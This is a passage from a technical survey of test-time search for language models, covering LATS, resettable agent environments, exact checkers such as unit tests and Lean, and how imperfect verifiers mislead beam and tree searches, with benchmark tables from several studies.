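Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on three kinds of task. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, HumanEval contains short programming problems, and WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. Reflexion, one of the baselines, retries the whole task with written reflections but does not use tree search.

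| Method | HotpotQA | HumanEval | WebShop, average score | WebShop, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% | 56.9% | 53.8 | 28% |
| ReAct, best of 50 or 30 | 38% | not given | 59.1 | 32% |
| Reflexion | 51% | 68.1% | 64.2 | 35% |
| LATS | 63% | 83.8% | 75.9 | 38% |

LATS's 63% on HotpotQA is closer to coverage than to the accuracy that a user without an answer key would get, because the environment reported whether each answer was right and the search could try again after a wrong one. Extra attempts alone do not explain the score, since the best of 250 separate ReAct attempts scored 42%. LATS fell to 37% without the model's ratings and to 42% with depth-first search in place of UCT. Removing the reflections lowered it only to 58%, a difference of five questions out of 100. Successful searches used about 173,000 tokens per question on average, a figure that excludes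 failed searches.

On HumanEval, the search had no access to the official tests. The model wrote four tests for each problem, and a program's score was the share it passed. Each node was a whole program, and LATS wrote up to 40 of them in eight rounds of five. The official tests then graded only the program it returned. This makes the result more useful than the one on HotpotQA. However, Zhou and colleagues did not report a run that used the same model-written tests to pick from 40 independent programs, so the benefit of the tree remains unclear. With GPT-4, LATS scored 92.7% and Reflexion 91.0%, a difference of about three problems.

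In WebShop, the average score measures how many of the requested features the chosen product has. LATS raised this score by 17 points over the best of 30 attempts but fully satisfied only three more of the 50 requests. Its reflections on this task were often too generic to help.

LATS fixes the number of children per node in advance, although some tasks need more fresh attempts and others need more work on a promising one. Sakana AI addressed this in 2025 with adaptive branching search (AB-MCTS). At each node, AB-MCTS uses the scores so far to estimate how good a new answer or a refinement of an existing one would be. It draws a random value from each estimate and takes the option with the higher value. The search tends to go deeper while refinements of a program keep passing more tests, and to try new answers when refinements stop helping.

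### Environments that can be reset

Every tree search has to return to earlier states and try other branches. In pure reasoning this is easy, because the program only has to give the model the text up to that point. But an agent's state also includes a website, a set of files or a database that its actions may have changed. Zhou and colleagues list the need to return to earlier states as one of the two main limitations of LATS, along with its heavy use of computation.

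To return to an earlier state, software can sometimes restore a complete saved copy of the environment, which works well for programs that run in an isolated container. It can also restart the environment and repeat the actions that led to that state. Koh and colleagues did this in 2024 for web agents, with a best-first search that always continues from the highest-rated state found so far. Repeating actions is slow, since returning to a page five clicks deep takes five clicks every time. It also fails if the same clicks no longer lead to the same page, for example because a product has sold out or a login has expired.

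The search can also use the language model to predict the results of actions, as RAP does, instead of taking those actions in the real environment. The quality of its plans then depends on the accuracy of the predictions. If the model predicts each new state correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all the predictions in a ten-step plan will be correct only about 60% of the time.

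Irreversible actions are a more serious problem. An attempt in WebShop ends with a purchase, so a search with 30 attempts could place 30 orders in a real shop. Discarding a branch of the tree doesn't cancel an order or recall an email. These effects also make the comparison between branches unfair. If an abandoned branch left an item in the shopping basket, the next branch starts from a different state, and its score partly reflects the earlier mistake.

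UCT makes this worse because it is built to try actions with few visits, including ones that look bad. Trying a bad move in a board game uses only computation, but an agent that tries an unexplored "delete account" button may do permanent damage. A developer can restrict the search to reversible actions, such as reading and drafting, and let the agent take an irreversible action only after the search finishes. The search then has to evaluate that action without observing its outcome, so it loses the feedback that LATS was designed to use.

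### An audit of workflow planning

Even where resetting is easy, a gain from tree search may come from something other than the tree. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this using disaster-response plans. Each plan combines some of 26 tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, and passes outputs from one tool to another. A plan counts as correct only if it exactly matches an expert-checked reference plan.

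Chen and colleagues took existing code for Monte Carlo tree search and disabled all but one of its five ways of extending a node. In practice, this version requested complete plans one after another, each independent of the earlier ones. They compared it with independent sampling under two prompts, the ordinary one and the tree search's own. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on 183 tasks, with every method using about 240,000 tokens per task.

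| Method | Right plan among the candidates | Right plan returned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling, ordinary prompt | 139 | 121 |
| Tree search, one way of extending | 153 | 131 |
| Independent sampling, tree search's prompt | 154 | 129 |
| Tree search, five ways of extending | 146 | 123 |

The prompt explains the tree search's apparent gain of 14 correctly planned tasks, because independent sampling with the same prompt did equally well. If the comparison had matched only the number of tokens, the gain would have seemed to come from the tree. The version with all five ways of extending a node did adapt to earlier results, but with GPT-4o-mini it was not significantly better than independent sampling. With Qwen3.5-9B it found right plans for significantly fewer tasks than independent sampling did (147 in each of two runs, against 159 and 162). Widening that search used 54% more tokens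 and found right plans for only three more tasks.

All the methods generated correct plans that they then failed to return. In each set of candidates, the vote picked a wrong plan on 18 to 34 tasks for which a correct one was available. On one task, 25 of 32 votes went to a wrong plan that ran independent steps in sequence. A verifier that had the tool descriptions corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 correct ones. Chen and colleagues also cite ToolPRMBench, a 2026 benchmark on which weak process reward models made tool-call selection worse.

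A separate pilot on 40 tasks tested UCT directly, against a tree search that chose its branches at random:

| Method | Right plan among the candidates | Right plan returned | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 35 | 32 | 989,000 |
| Tree search, random selection | 37 | 29 | 1,064,000 |
| Tree search, UCT selection | 35 | 31 | 979,000 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. UCT used the rewards, since it chose the child with the highest average reward in 248 of 501 decisions, compared with an expected 146 for random choice. But many of those children were finished plans, and revisiting one produces nothing new. About 33% of UCT's trials reached no new node, compared with 24% under random selection. A search that closed off finished plans would avoid these repeat visits.

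The pilot is weak evidence against UCT in general. Independent sampling found a right plan for 35 of the 40 tasks, so even a perfect search could have added only five. A gain of five gives p = 0.06 in the paper's test, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. There was more room to improve the plans returned, but UCT showed no clear advantage there either. The benchmark also never runs the tools, so the search, unlike LATS, had no observations to guide it.

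## Search with an exact checker

In the disaster-planning experiments, every method generated correct plans and then failed to return some of them. An exact checker prevents this because the search tests each candidate as it appears and returns the first one that passes. Accuracy then equals coverage, and every extra sample can help.

### Coverage on programs and proofs

Brown and colleagues measured this on tasks that a program can check, including SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues from GitHub. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's unit tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt each.

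Repeated attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. At equal compute, the better model size depends on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered more mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model nearly always did better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Eight older models from the Pythia family solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples each.

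On most tasks, coverage c rose with the number of samples k roughly as

c = exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative constants that depend on the model and the task. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It would reach about 65% at 1,000 attempts, which is nine more points for four times the compute. The formula is only a rough guide, and it fitted Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on formal proofs poorly.

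On GSM8K and MATH, where a user has no exact checker, coverage also kept rising, but majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting all levelled off at around 100 samples. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions whose answers were marked correct and found sound reasoning in 96, so a better verifier would have had correct solutions to select.

### Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

A proof assistant checks every step of an argument, but unit tests only run a program on some inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied programs that pass the tests but are still wrong. They accepted or rejected programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of programming problems, then checked the accepted programs with much larger test suites. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list.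 A program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

More samples do not fix this, because each new sample has the same chance of being a wrong program that passes. Let r be the chance that a sample is right, c the chance that the tests accept a right program, and s the chance that they reject a wrong one. If the search returns the first program that passes, then with unlimited samples that program is right with probability

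cr ÷ [cr + (1 − s)(1 − r)]

Stroebl and colleagues estimated these values for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, with c = 1 and s = 0.75, and split the tasks into easy and hard. The last row of the table follows from the formula.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 58% | 42% | 100% |
| One sample is right | 87% | 13% | 56% |
| Returned program is right, unlimited samples | 96% | 37% | 72% |

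At these values, a stronger model that is right 75% of the time with one sample beats Llama-3.1-8B at any budget. In the experiments, weaker models also produced more of these false positives, and many of these models could not have matched a single GPT-4o sample even with unlimited attempts. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect.

If a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts can be very small. The search solves most easy tasks right away, so the remaining tasks are mostly hard, and on these a program that passes is more likely wrong than right. After two rejections, 97% of the remaining tasks in the example are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the search should stop after two attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment.

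The limit applies to a search that returns the first program to pass a fixed set of tests. More tests, or a vote among the programs that pass, might raise it, but Stroebl and colleagues did not try either. The limit also affects how to read the SWE-bench result, because Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose fixes and to grade them, so a wrong fix that passed counted as a success.

Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had reference solutions that failed the tests, sometimes because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. False rejections usually do less damage than false acceptances. If the tests reject half of correct programs at random, the search needs about twice as many samples to find one that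 passes.

### Checking part of an answer

For many tasks, no program can check a whole answer, but some facts in it can be checked. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of partial checking on questions about medical images. The method samples 16 answers and lists the claims they make, such as the type of scan or the part of the body. It then uses a limited budget to check the claims most likely to change which answer it picks. One check can support some answers and count against others.

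In the ideal case, 64 candidate answers cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Checking each claim exactly identifies the right answer in six checks, while testing whole answers one at a time takes about 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

The checks in the experiments were far from exact. The method gives each type of check a reliability κ, where 0.5 means that it carries no information, and updates an answer's score s by

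logit(new s) = logit(s) ± logit(κ), where logit(x) = log(x ÷ (1 − x))

A supporting check with κ = 0.7 raises a score of 0.40 to 0.61. The language model's checks of single claims had κ between 0.50 and 0.54, and at 0.54 the score rises only to 0.44. Accuracy was 0.26 to 0.58 points higher than with a plain vote on the four benchmarks, but on two of them the gain was within the noise. Zhang and colleagues estimated κ on the same questions they used for the test, which tends to make the method look better than it is. On the hardest benchmark, the vote was wrong on 1,333 of 2,000 questions. For 706 of those, none of the 16 answers was right, so checking could not have helped.

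### How proof search works in Lean

Lean can check a proof while the search is still building it. A state consists of the facts available so far and the goals that remain to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the state. *LeanDojo-v2* (2026), a software library for proof search, treats each state as a node of the search and each tactic as an edge. Here is a complete proof, with one mistake, that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

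| Tactic | What Lean returns |
|---|---|
| (start) | goal: P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| intro h | new fact h: P ∧ Q; goal: Q ∧ P |
| constructor | two goals: Q and P |
| exact h.1 | error, because h.1 proves P and the goal is Q |
| exact h.2 | one goal left: P |
| exact h.1 | no goals left, so the proof is complete |

Lean checks whether a tactic is legal, but not whether it helps complete the proof. To prove "P or Q", a search may choose to prove P. Lean accepts that move even if P is false and only Q is true, which leaves the search with a goal it can't prove. A proof search therefore still needs an estimate of which states are promising, but a bad estimate can only waste time, not make Lean accept a false proof.

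*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the state of a proof, proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero then decides which states to expand. For training, a language model translated about a million problems into 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove.

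The tree has two kinds of branching. When the search tries several tactics in one state, only one has to work. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search must prove them all, but it can work on each separately and keep the proofs it has finished. Suppose a theorem splits into two equally long parts and the generator proves each part 10% of the time. An attempt at the whole proof then succeeds 1% of the time, so it takes 100 attempts on average. Proving the parts separately takes about ten attempts at each, so the generator writes about a tenth as much text.

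AlphaProof scores a split by its longest branch, not by the total number of tactics. Two branches of four tactics each therefore score better than branches of one and seven. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage splits into parts of similar difficulty.

### Tree search and whole proofs

Other provers write a whole proof before submitting it to Lean. If Lean rejects the proof, the program can sample another or give the model Lean's error messages and have it repair the proof. Hubert and colleagues compared AlphaProof with two such provers from 2025, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The benchmarks were miniF2F (high-school competition problems), past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems excluding geometry, and problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

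| Prover | Compute per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | not given | 80.7% | not given | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | not given | 88.9% | not given | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, tree search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, with extra training | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
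| AlphaProof, with extra training | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof has a large lead on the Putnam problems, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of tree search, because AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU days and the compute budgets of the other two provers are missing. The rows for AlphaProof alone show the effect of search more clearly. Raising the search budget 360-fold, from two minutes to twelve hours, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on the Putnam problems, or a little over one point per doubling of compute.

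The last two rows include extra training as well as search. For each problem, a language model writes many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them before it tries the original again. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof used this method to prove three of the five non-geometry problems, and each took two to three days. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model suggested hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

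Both approaches remain in use. *Reap* (2026), which presents a smaller tree-search prover inspired by AlphaProof, lists BFS-Prover-V2 among current step-by-step provers and Goedel-Prover-V2 among those that write whole proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, the largest version of Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 88.1% of miniF2F without repair and 90.4% when it could revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages. That is five or six more problems out of 244, and the revisions take extra tokens.

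Writing whole proofs lets a model plan the argument at length before it commits to any tactic, and it needs far fewer calls to Lean. But the model has to guess what each proof state will look like. *LeanTree* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which showing a model the intermediate states worked better than having it write proofs without seeing them.

The software around Lean can introduce errors. AlphaProof, for example, temporarily marks the other goals as proved while it works on one. A fault in this bookkeeping could make an unfinished proof look complete, and LeanTree needed protection against false positives too. The safeguard, which AlphaProof uses, is to run the finished proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every step.

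### The proofs of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results from an unreleased model on 372 open math problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. According to the project's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

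OpenAI has published little about how the model found these proofs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. If that average leaves out failed attempts and they took equally long, the total compute per success was equivalent to about 32 hours. These figures don't show whether the model sampled many proofs, searched a tree or wrote one long chain of reasoning. OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results.

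The local smoothing conjecture is a 1991 problem about how waves focus. Yang Liang (2026) writes on the Chinese news site DoNews that OpenAI obtained a proof on October 18 and finished the Lean version the next day. On this account, Lean confirmed a proof that already existed, whereas in AlphaProof it responds to every tactic during the search.

Brown and colleagues suggested in 2024 that translating ordinary mathematics into Lean would make exact checking possible for more problems. This is far more practical when translating a research-level proof takes one day. But Lean checks only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that it means the same as the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, nobody had done this for the 372 results.

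A Lean proof may also cover only part of a paper. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere in its topology but not in its smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that it exists. As GeekRadar (2026) explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, the six accompanying papers also state broader results, for example that there are infinitely many such spaces. The accepted theorem does not cover those results.

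## How an imperfect verifier misleads a search

Lean rejects every false proof, however long the search runs. Trained and prompted verifiers, however, give some wrong steps high scores, and a search that considers more candidates is more likely to find one. Best-of-N can lose accuracy this way. A step-by-step search runs the same risk at every step, and one bad choice early on can rule out every correct solution.

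### Why the top score is too high

Write the score of candidate i as its true quality plus an error:

s_i = μ_i + ε_i

Here μ_i could be the continuation value, and ε_i is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good. Their errors average about zero, but the search picks the highest score, which belongs to the candidate with the highest ε_i. If the noise is normally distributed, this selection bias averages 1.77σ. It is 0.56σ with two candidates, 1.03σ with four and 2.34σ with 64. With n candidates, it grows roughly as σ√(2 ln n) when n is large.

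The bias matters whenever a program treats the winning score as an estimate of quality. For example, a tree search that backs up the maximum rates a branch with 16 children, on average, 1.2σ higher than an equally good branch with two. The search then tends to return to the branches it has already expanded most.

### A limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use selection bias to estimate how wide a beam search should be. They assume that one of n candidates is right and the other n − 1 are wrong, with a quality gap of Δ between them. The right candidate gets a single draw of noise, so its expected score is just its quality. The best-scored wrong candidate gets the luckiest of n − 1 draws, which adds about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) to its expected score. The two expected scores are equal when

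n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Beyond this number, Dalal and colleagues expect search to do worse than taking a single sample. The table gives this threshold for three values of Δ/σ. The last two columns, calculated from the same assumptions, compare picking the top-scoring candidate with picking one at random from a pool of that size.

| Δ/σ | Threshold n | Top-scored candidate is right | Random pick is right |
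|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 71% | 13% |
| 3 | 91 | 69% | 1% |

The threshold is very sensitive to the verifier's quality. If Δ/σ is 2, halving the noise raises it to 4 and raises the threshold from 8 to about 3,000. In the paper's beam search, each of k prefixes gets k continuations, so a width of four produces 16 candidates per step and requires Δ/σ of about 2.3.

### When selection does harm

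The last two columns of the table show a problem with the argument. At the threshold, the top-scored candidate is right far more often than a random pick, and past the threshold it is still right more often. With Δ/σ = 1 and eight candidates, the top-scored candidate is right 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

Assuming exactly one right candidate also makes larger pools look worse than they are, because a real generator would produce more right candidates as well as more wrong ones. Suppose each candidate is right 20% of the time and Δ/σ is still 1. The top-scored candidate is then right 38% of the time in a pool of four, 56% in a pool of 16 and 70% in a pool of 64. With bell-shaped noise of equal size, a higher score is always stronger evidence that a candidate is right. A larger pool has a higher top score on average, so accuracy keeps rising. Choosing the top-scored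 candidate is therefore still the right decision, even though its score is too high.

To cause actual harm, the verifier must therefore make a different kind of error. The error could be systematic. If the verifier overrates a particular mistake by more than the quality gap every time it occurs, a large pool will usually contain that mistake and the search will usually choose it. The verifier's scores could also be noisier for wrong candidates, as Yano and colleagues found in the scores of many finished solutions.

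The verifier's errors can also be correlated if it scores similar reasoning in similar ways. Suppose all the right candidates for a problem share one scoring error and all the wrong ones share another. With Δ/σ = 1, the right group gets the higher score on 76% of problems. If the generator is right 90% of the time, choosing the top-scoring candidate from a large pool lowers accuracy to 76%.

### Two scorers in the same search

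Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search with two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was the Math-Shepherd process reward model, and the other was the generator's own perplexity, which is higher when the generator assigns a text lower probability. Low perplexity means high confidence, so the search ranked low-perplexity text higher.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
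|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

All three generators improved with the process reward model, and none did with perplexity. The standard errors at width four are about three points, so the two losses with perplexity are less certain than they look. The experiment stops at width four because one run on one subject already took about a week on a GPU.

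These results show that the choice of scorer matters a lot, but they don't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the flat and falling curves that the threshold for perplexity must be low. If independent noise were the only problem, perplexity would have given a small gain instead of a loss. A systematic preference for fluent or predictable text would explain the losses better.

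The paper also looks for warning signs that need no answer key. In high-school biology with the Mistral model, the two top candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. In one case, a wrong answer beat the right one by 0.009. A small margin is an ambiguous sign, though, because the top two candidates may both be right. A more reliable method, which the paper also suggests, is to compare widths one and two on a small set of problems with known answers and stop widening the beam if width two brings no gain.

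### Errors over many steps

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, study what happens when a search makes many selections in a row. They call a prefix viable if at least one right solution begins with it. A greedy search, which keeps only the top-scored prefix, fails when it picks a non-viable one. With R viable and W non-viable candidates, the chance of failure at a step is at least

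Φ(λ/σ)^R × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^W]

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve draw falls below x, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise. The cutoff λ can be any number. The first factor is the chance that every viable candidate has an error below λ. The second is the chance that at least one non-viable candidate has an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to overtake them all.

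For two viable candidates, 14 non-viable ones and Γ = 2σ, the best choice of λ gives a failure rate of at least 7% per step. If every step is like this, the search gets through ten steps without a failure at most 48% of the time and twenty steps at most 23% of the time. A beam that keeps four prefixes fails only when it loses all its viable ones, and the same kind of bound drops to about 0.5% per step.

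As with the threshold, this doesn't show that search is worse than sampling. A random pick from the same 16 candidates would be viable only one time in eight, and an ordinary solution also has to get through every step. The argument also depends on a lost prefix staying lost. By the paper's definition, a prefix that contains an error is still viable if some correct solution includes the error and later corrects it. Few prefixes are lost in that sense, and in practice the outcome depends on how often the generator recovers.

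Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, is aimed at correlated errors. When it chooses which m prefixes to keep, it maximises

(sum of their scores) − B × √(sum of K_ij over all pairs i, j of kept prefixes)

where K_ij is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1, and the sum includes each prefix paired with itself. Similarity comes from the process reward model's internal representation of the text. If similar prefixes have similar errors, the penalty is the largest total error that the kept set could have, with B setting the overall size of the errors.

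Suppose two nearly identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.89, and an unrelated one scores 0.80. Ordinary beam search that keeps two prefixes would keep the nearly identical pair. With B = 0.5, maximin search gives that pair 1.79 − 1.00 = 0.79 and gives the first and third prefixes 1.70 − 0.71 = 0.99, so it keeps the first and third. If the verifier has overrated the first line of reasoning, the search can still continue from the unrelated prefix.

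The experiments used a small process reward model, Skywork-o1-PRM-1.5B. The two searches generated 16 or 64 candidates per step and kept a quarter of them, while best-of-N used 16 or 64 full solutions.

| Generator, benchmark, budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
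| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024, 16 | 16.7% | 8.9% | 16.7% |

Ordinary beam search was no better than best-of-N in most of these settings. Maximin search was slightly better than both on MATH-500 and added only about 0.3% to the running time. The paper reports an average improvement over beam search of 17–35%, but this is a relative figure that depends heavily on AIME, where two or three extra questions out of 30 can nearly double a score. Average gains calculated from the paper's listed accuracies range from 3% to 28% across the four combinations of generator and budget.

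Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1.0, ordinary beam search fell from 71% to 62%, a relative loss of 12.7%, while maximin search lost 1.4%. This shows that maximin search depends less on exact scores. But the noise was independent for each prefix, so the test gives little evidence of how maximin search handles the correlated errors it was designed for.

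### Search compared with repeated sampling

A search can be much more likely than a single sample to find a correct solution, yet less likely than a large set of samples. Suppose a generator has a 90% chance of staying on track at each of ten steps. One solution is right 35% of the time, and a set of 16 independent solutions includes a right one 99.9% of the time. A greedy search that makes a fatal choice at only 2% of steps succeeds 82% of the time. Its coverage is lower than that of the 16 samples because a single bad choice ends the search, while a bad step in one sample leaves the other 15 unaffected.

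Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this pattern in experiments with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. Their beam search tried eight candidates for each prefix it kept. One of their two verifiers estimated the continuation value. The other, trained on the Math-Shepherd data, estimated whether each step was correct. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. The problems come from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. For the last column, Yu and colleagues trained the models only on levels 1 to 4.

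| Verifier | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation value | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Continuation value | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Step correctness | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Step correctness | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search did better when each method produced one solution but worse when each produced 32. It did worst by comparison on harder problems, the ones search is supposed to help with. Adding candidates per step while keeping the beam size at eight didn't help and sometimes lowered coverage.

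The rows for each verifier compare search and sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions, not equal compute. Search generates about eight steps for every one that sampling generates. If both generated the same number of steps, a search that finishes one solution would be compared with about eight samples, so search's early lead is smaller than it appears. Its later deficit would be larger, because sampling could produce about 256 solutions instead of 32.

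However, Yu and colleagues measured coverage, and choosing among the 32 samples without an exact checker might lose much of the extra coverage that sampling provides. The experiment is most relevant to programs and proofs, and it doesn't show that search returns worse answers to ordinary mathematics problems.

To find out why search failed, Yu and colleagues completed each prefix several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by continuation values, the search had at least one valid prefix at some step but kept none. They attribute these failures to the verifier. These percentages are probably too high, because the validity test is easy to pass. On MATH, each prefix got 16 completions and each step had 64 candidates. If every candidate had only a 1% chance of success per completion, at least one would almost certainly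 pass the test, even though no verifier could have made a good choice.

Yu and colleagues' test of random selection, a remedy similar to the resampling methods described earlier, gives better evidence of verifier error. They drew the eight prefixes at random, with a slight preference for higher scores. At a temperature of 10, scores between 0 and 1 change the relative chance of selection by only about 10%, so the draw is nearly uniform. Yet the rate of keeping at least one valid prefix was higher than with the top eight, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on the level-5 problems left out of training. The top eight prefixes are probably too alike and share the same mistakes, and such correlated errors can make selection worse than chance. These gains are for single selection steps, and Yu and colleagues did not report whether the whole search solved more problems.

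### No gain over best-of-N

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared accuracy instead of coverage on 23 mathematics benchmarks. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier. Coverage with eight samples was 79.8%.

| Method | Average accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
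| Majority voting, 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8, last step's score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

No search beat best-of-8, although beam search used 2.6 times as many tokens and Monte Carlo tree search eleven times as many. In the greedy searches, going from six to 20 candidates per step more than tripled the tokens without improving accuracy. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps sampling next steps until the expected increase in the top score is too small to justify another sample. It reached 71.4% at best. Evidently, steps with higher scores were not necessarily better.

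Two of the low scores have other explanations. Best-first search reached a finished solution on only 53% of problems. The average for Monte Carlo tree search includes a score of 31.7% on the science and engineering part of MMLU, where best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that benchmark, the averages are 73.0% for Monte Carlo tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8. Monte Carlo tree search was about as accurate as best-of-8 on most benchmarks but used much more computation. It used the verifier's scores only for finished solutions, so it avoided the less reliable scores for partial ones.

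The study found that the correlation between the verifier's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this decline is unavoidable because the outcome is less settled early on. If every first step had a 50% chance of success, even perfect scores would not correlate with the outcome. Whatever the cause, a search has to make its early choices using these weaker scores, while best-of-N can wait for the final score. The correlation was also lower on most of the other benchmarks than on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the verifier's training problems.

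### How accurate the verifier has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared best-of-5 with repeated revision of whole programs and with tree search, using a simulated verifier whose accuracy they controlled. The verifier scored each candidate against the answer key, then replaced the score s with 1 − s in a set share of cases. The generator, CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K.

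Tree search did worse than the other methods at verifier accuracies up to 80%, and overtook them at about 90%. The errors in this simulation were independent, but the earlier argument that independent errors do no harm doesn't apply here because the scores have a maximum. A wrong program with a flipped score can get a perfect 1, which no correct program can beat.

The search also scored each new step by the best of its completions, which gives a wrong step several chances to get a high score. If a step has five completions, all wrong, and the verifier errs 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets a high score. With an error rate of 10%, the chance falls to 41%.

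The table compares the perfect simulated verifier with a real one. Chen and colleagues trained the real verifier, a version of CodeLlama-13B, to judge queries, and also gave it the results of running them.

| Benchmark and verifier | Best-of-5 | Revision | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, trained verifier | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Spider, perfect verifier | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird, trained verifier | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
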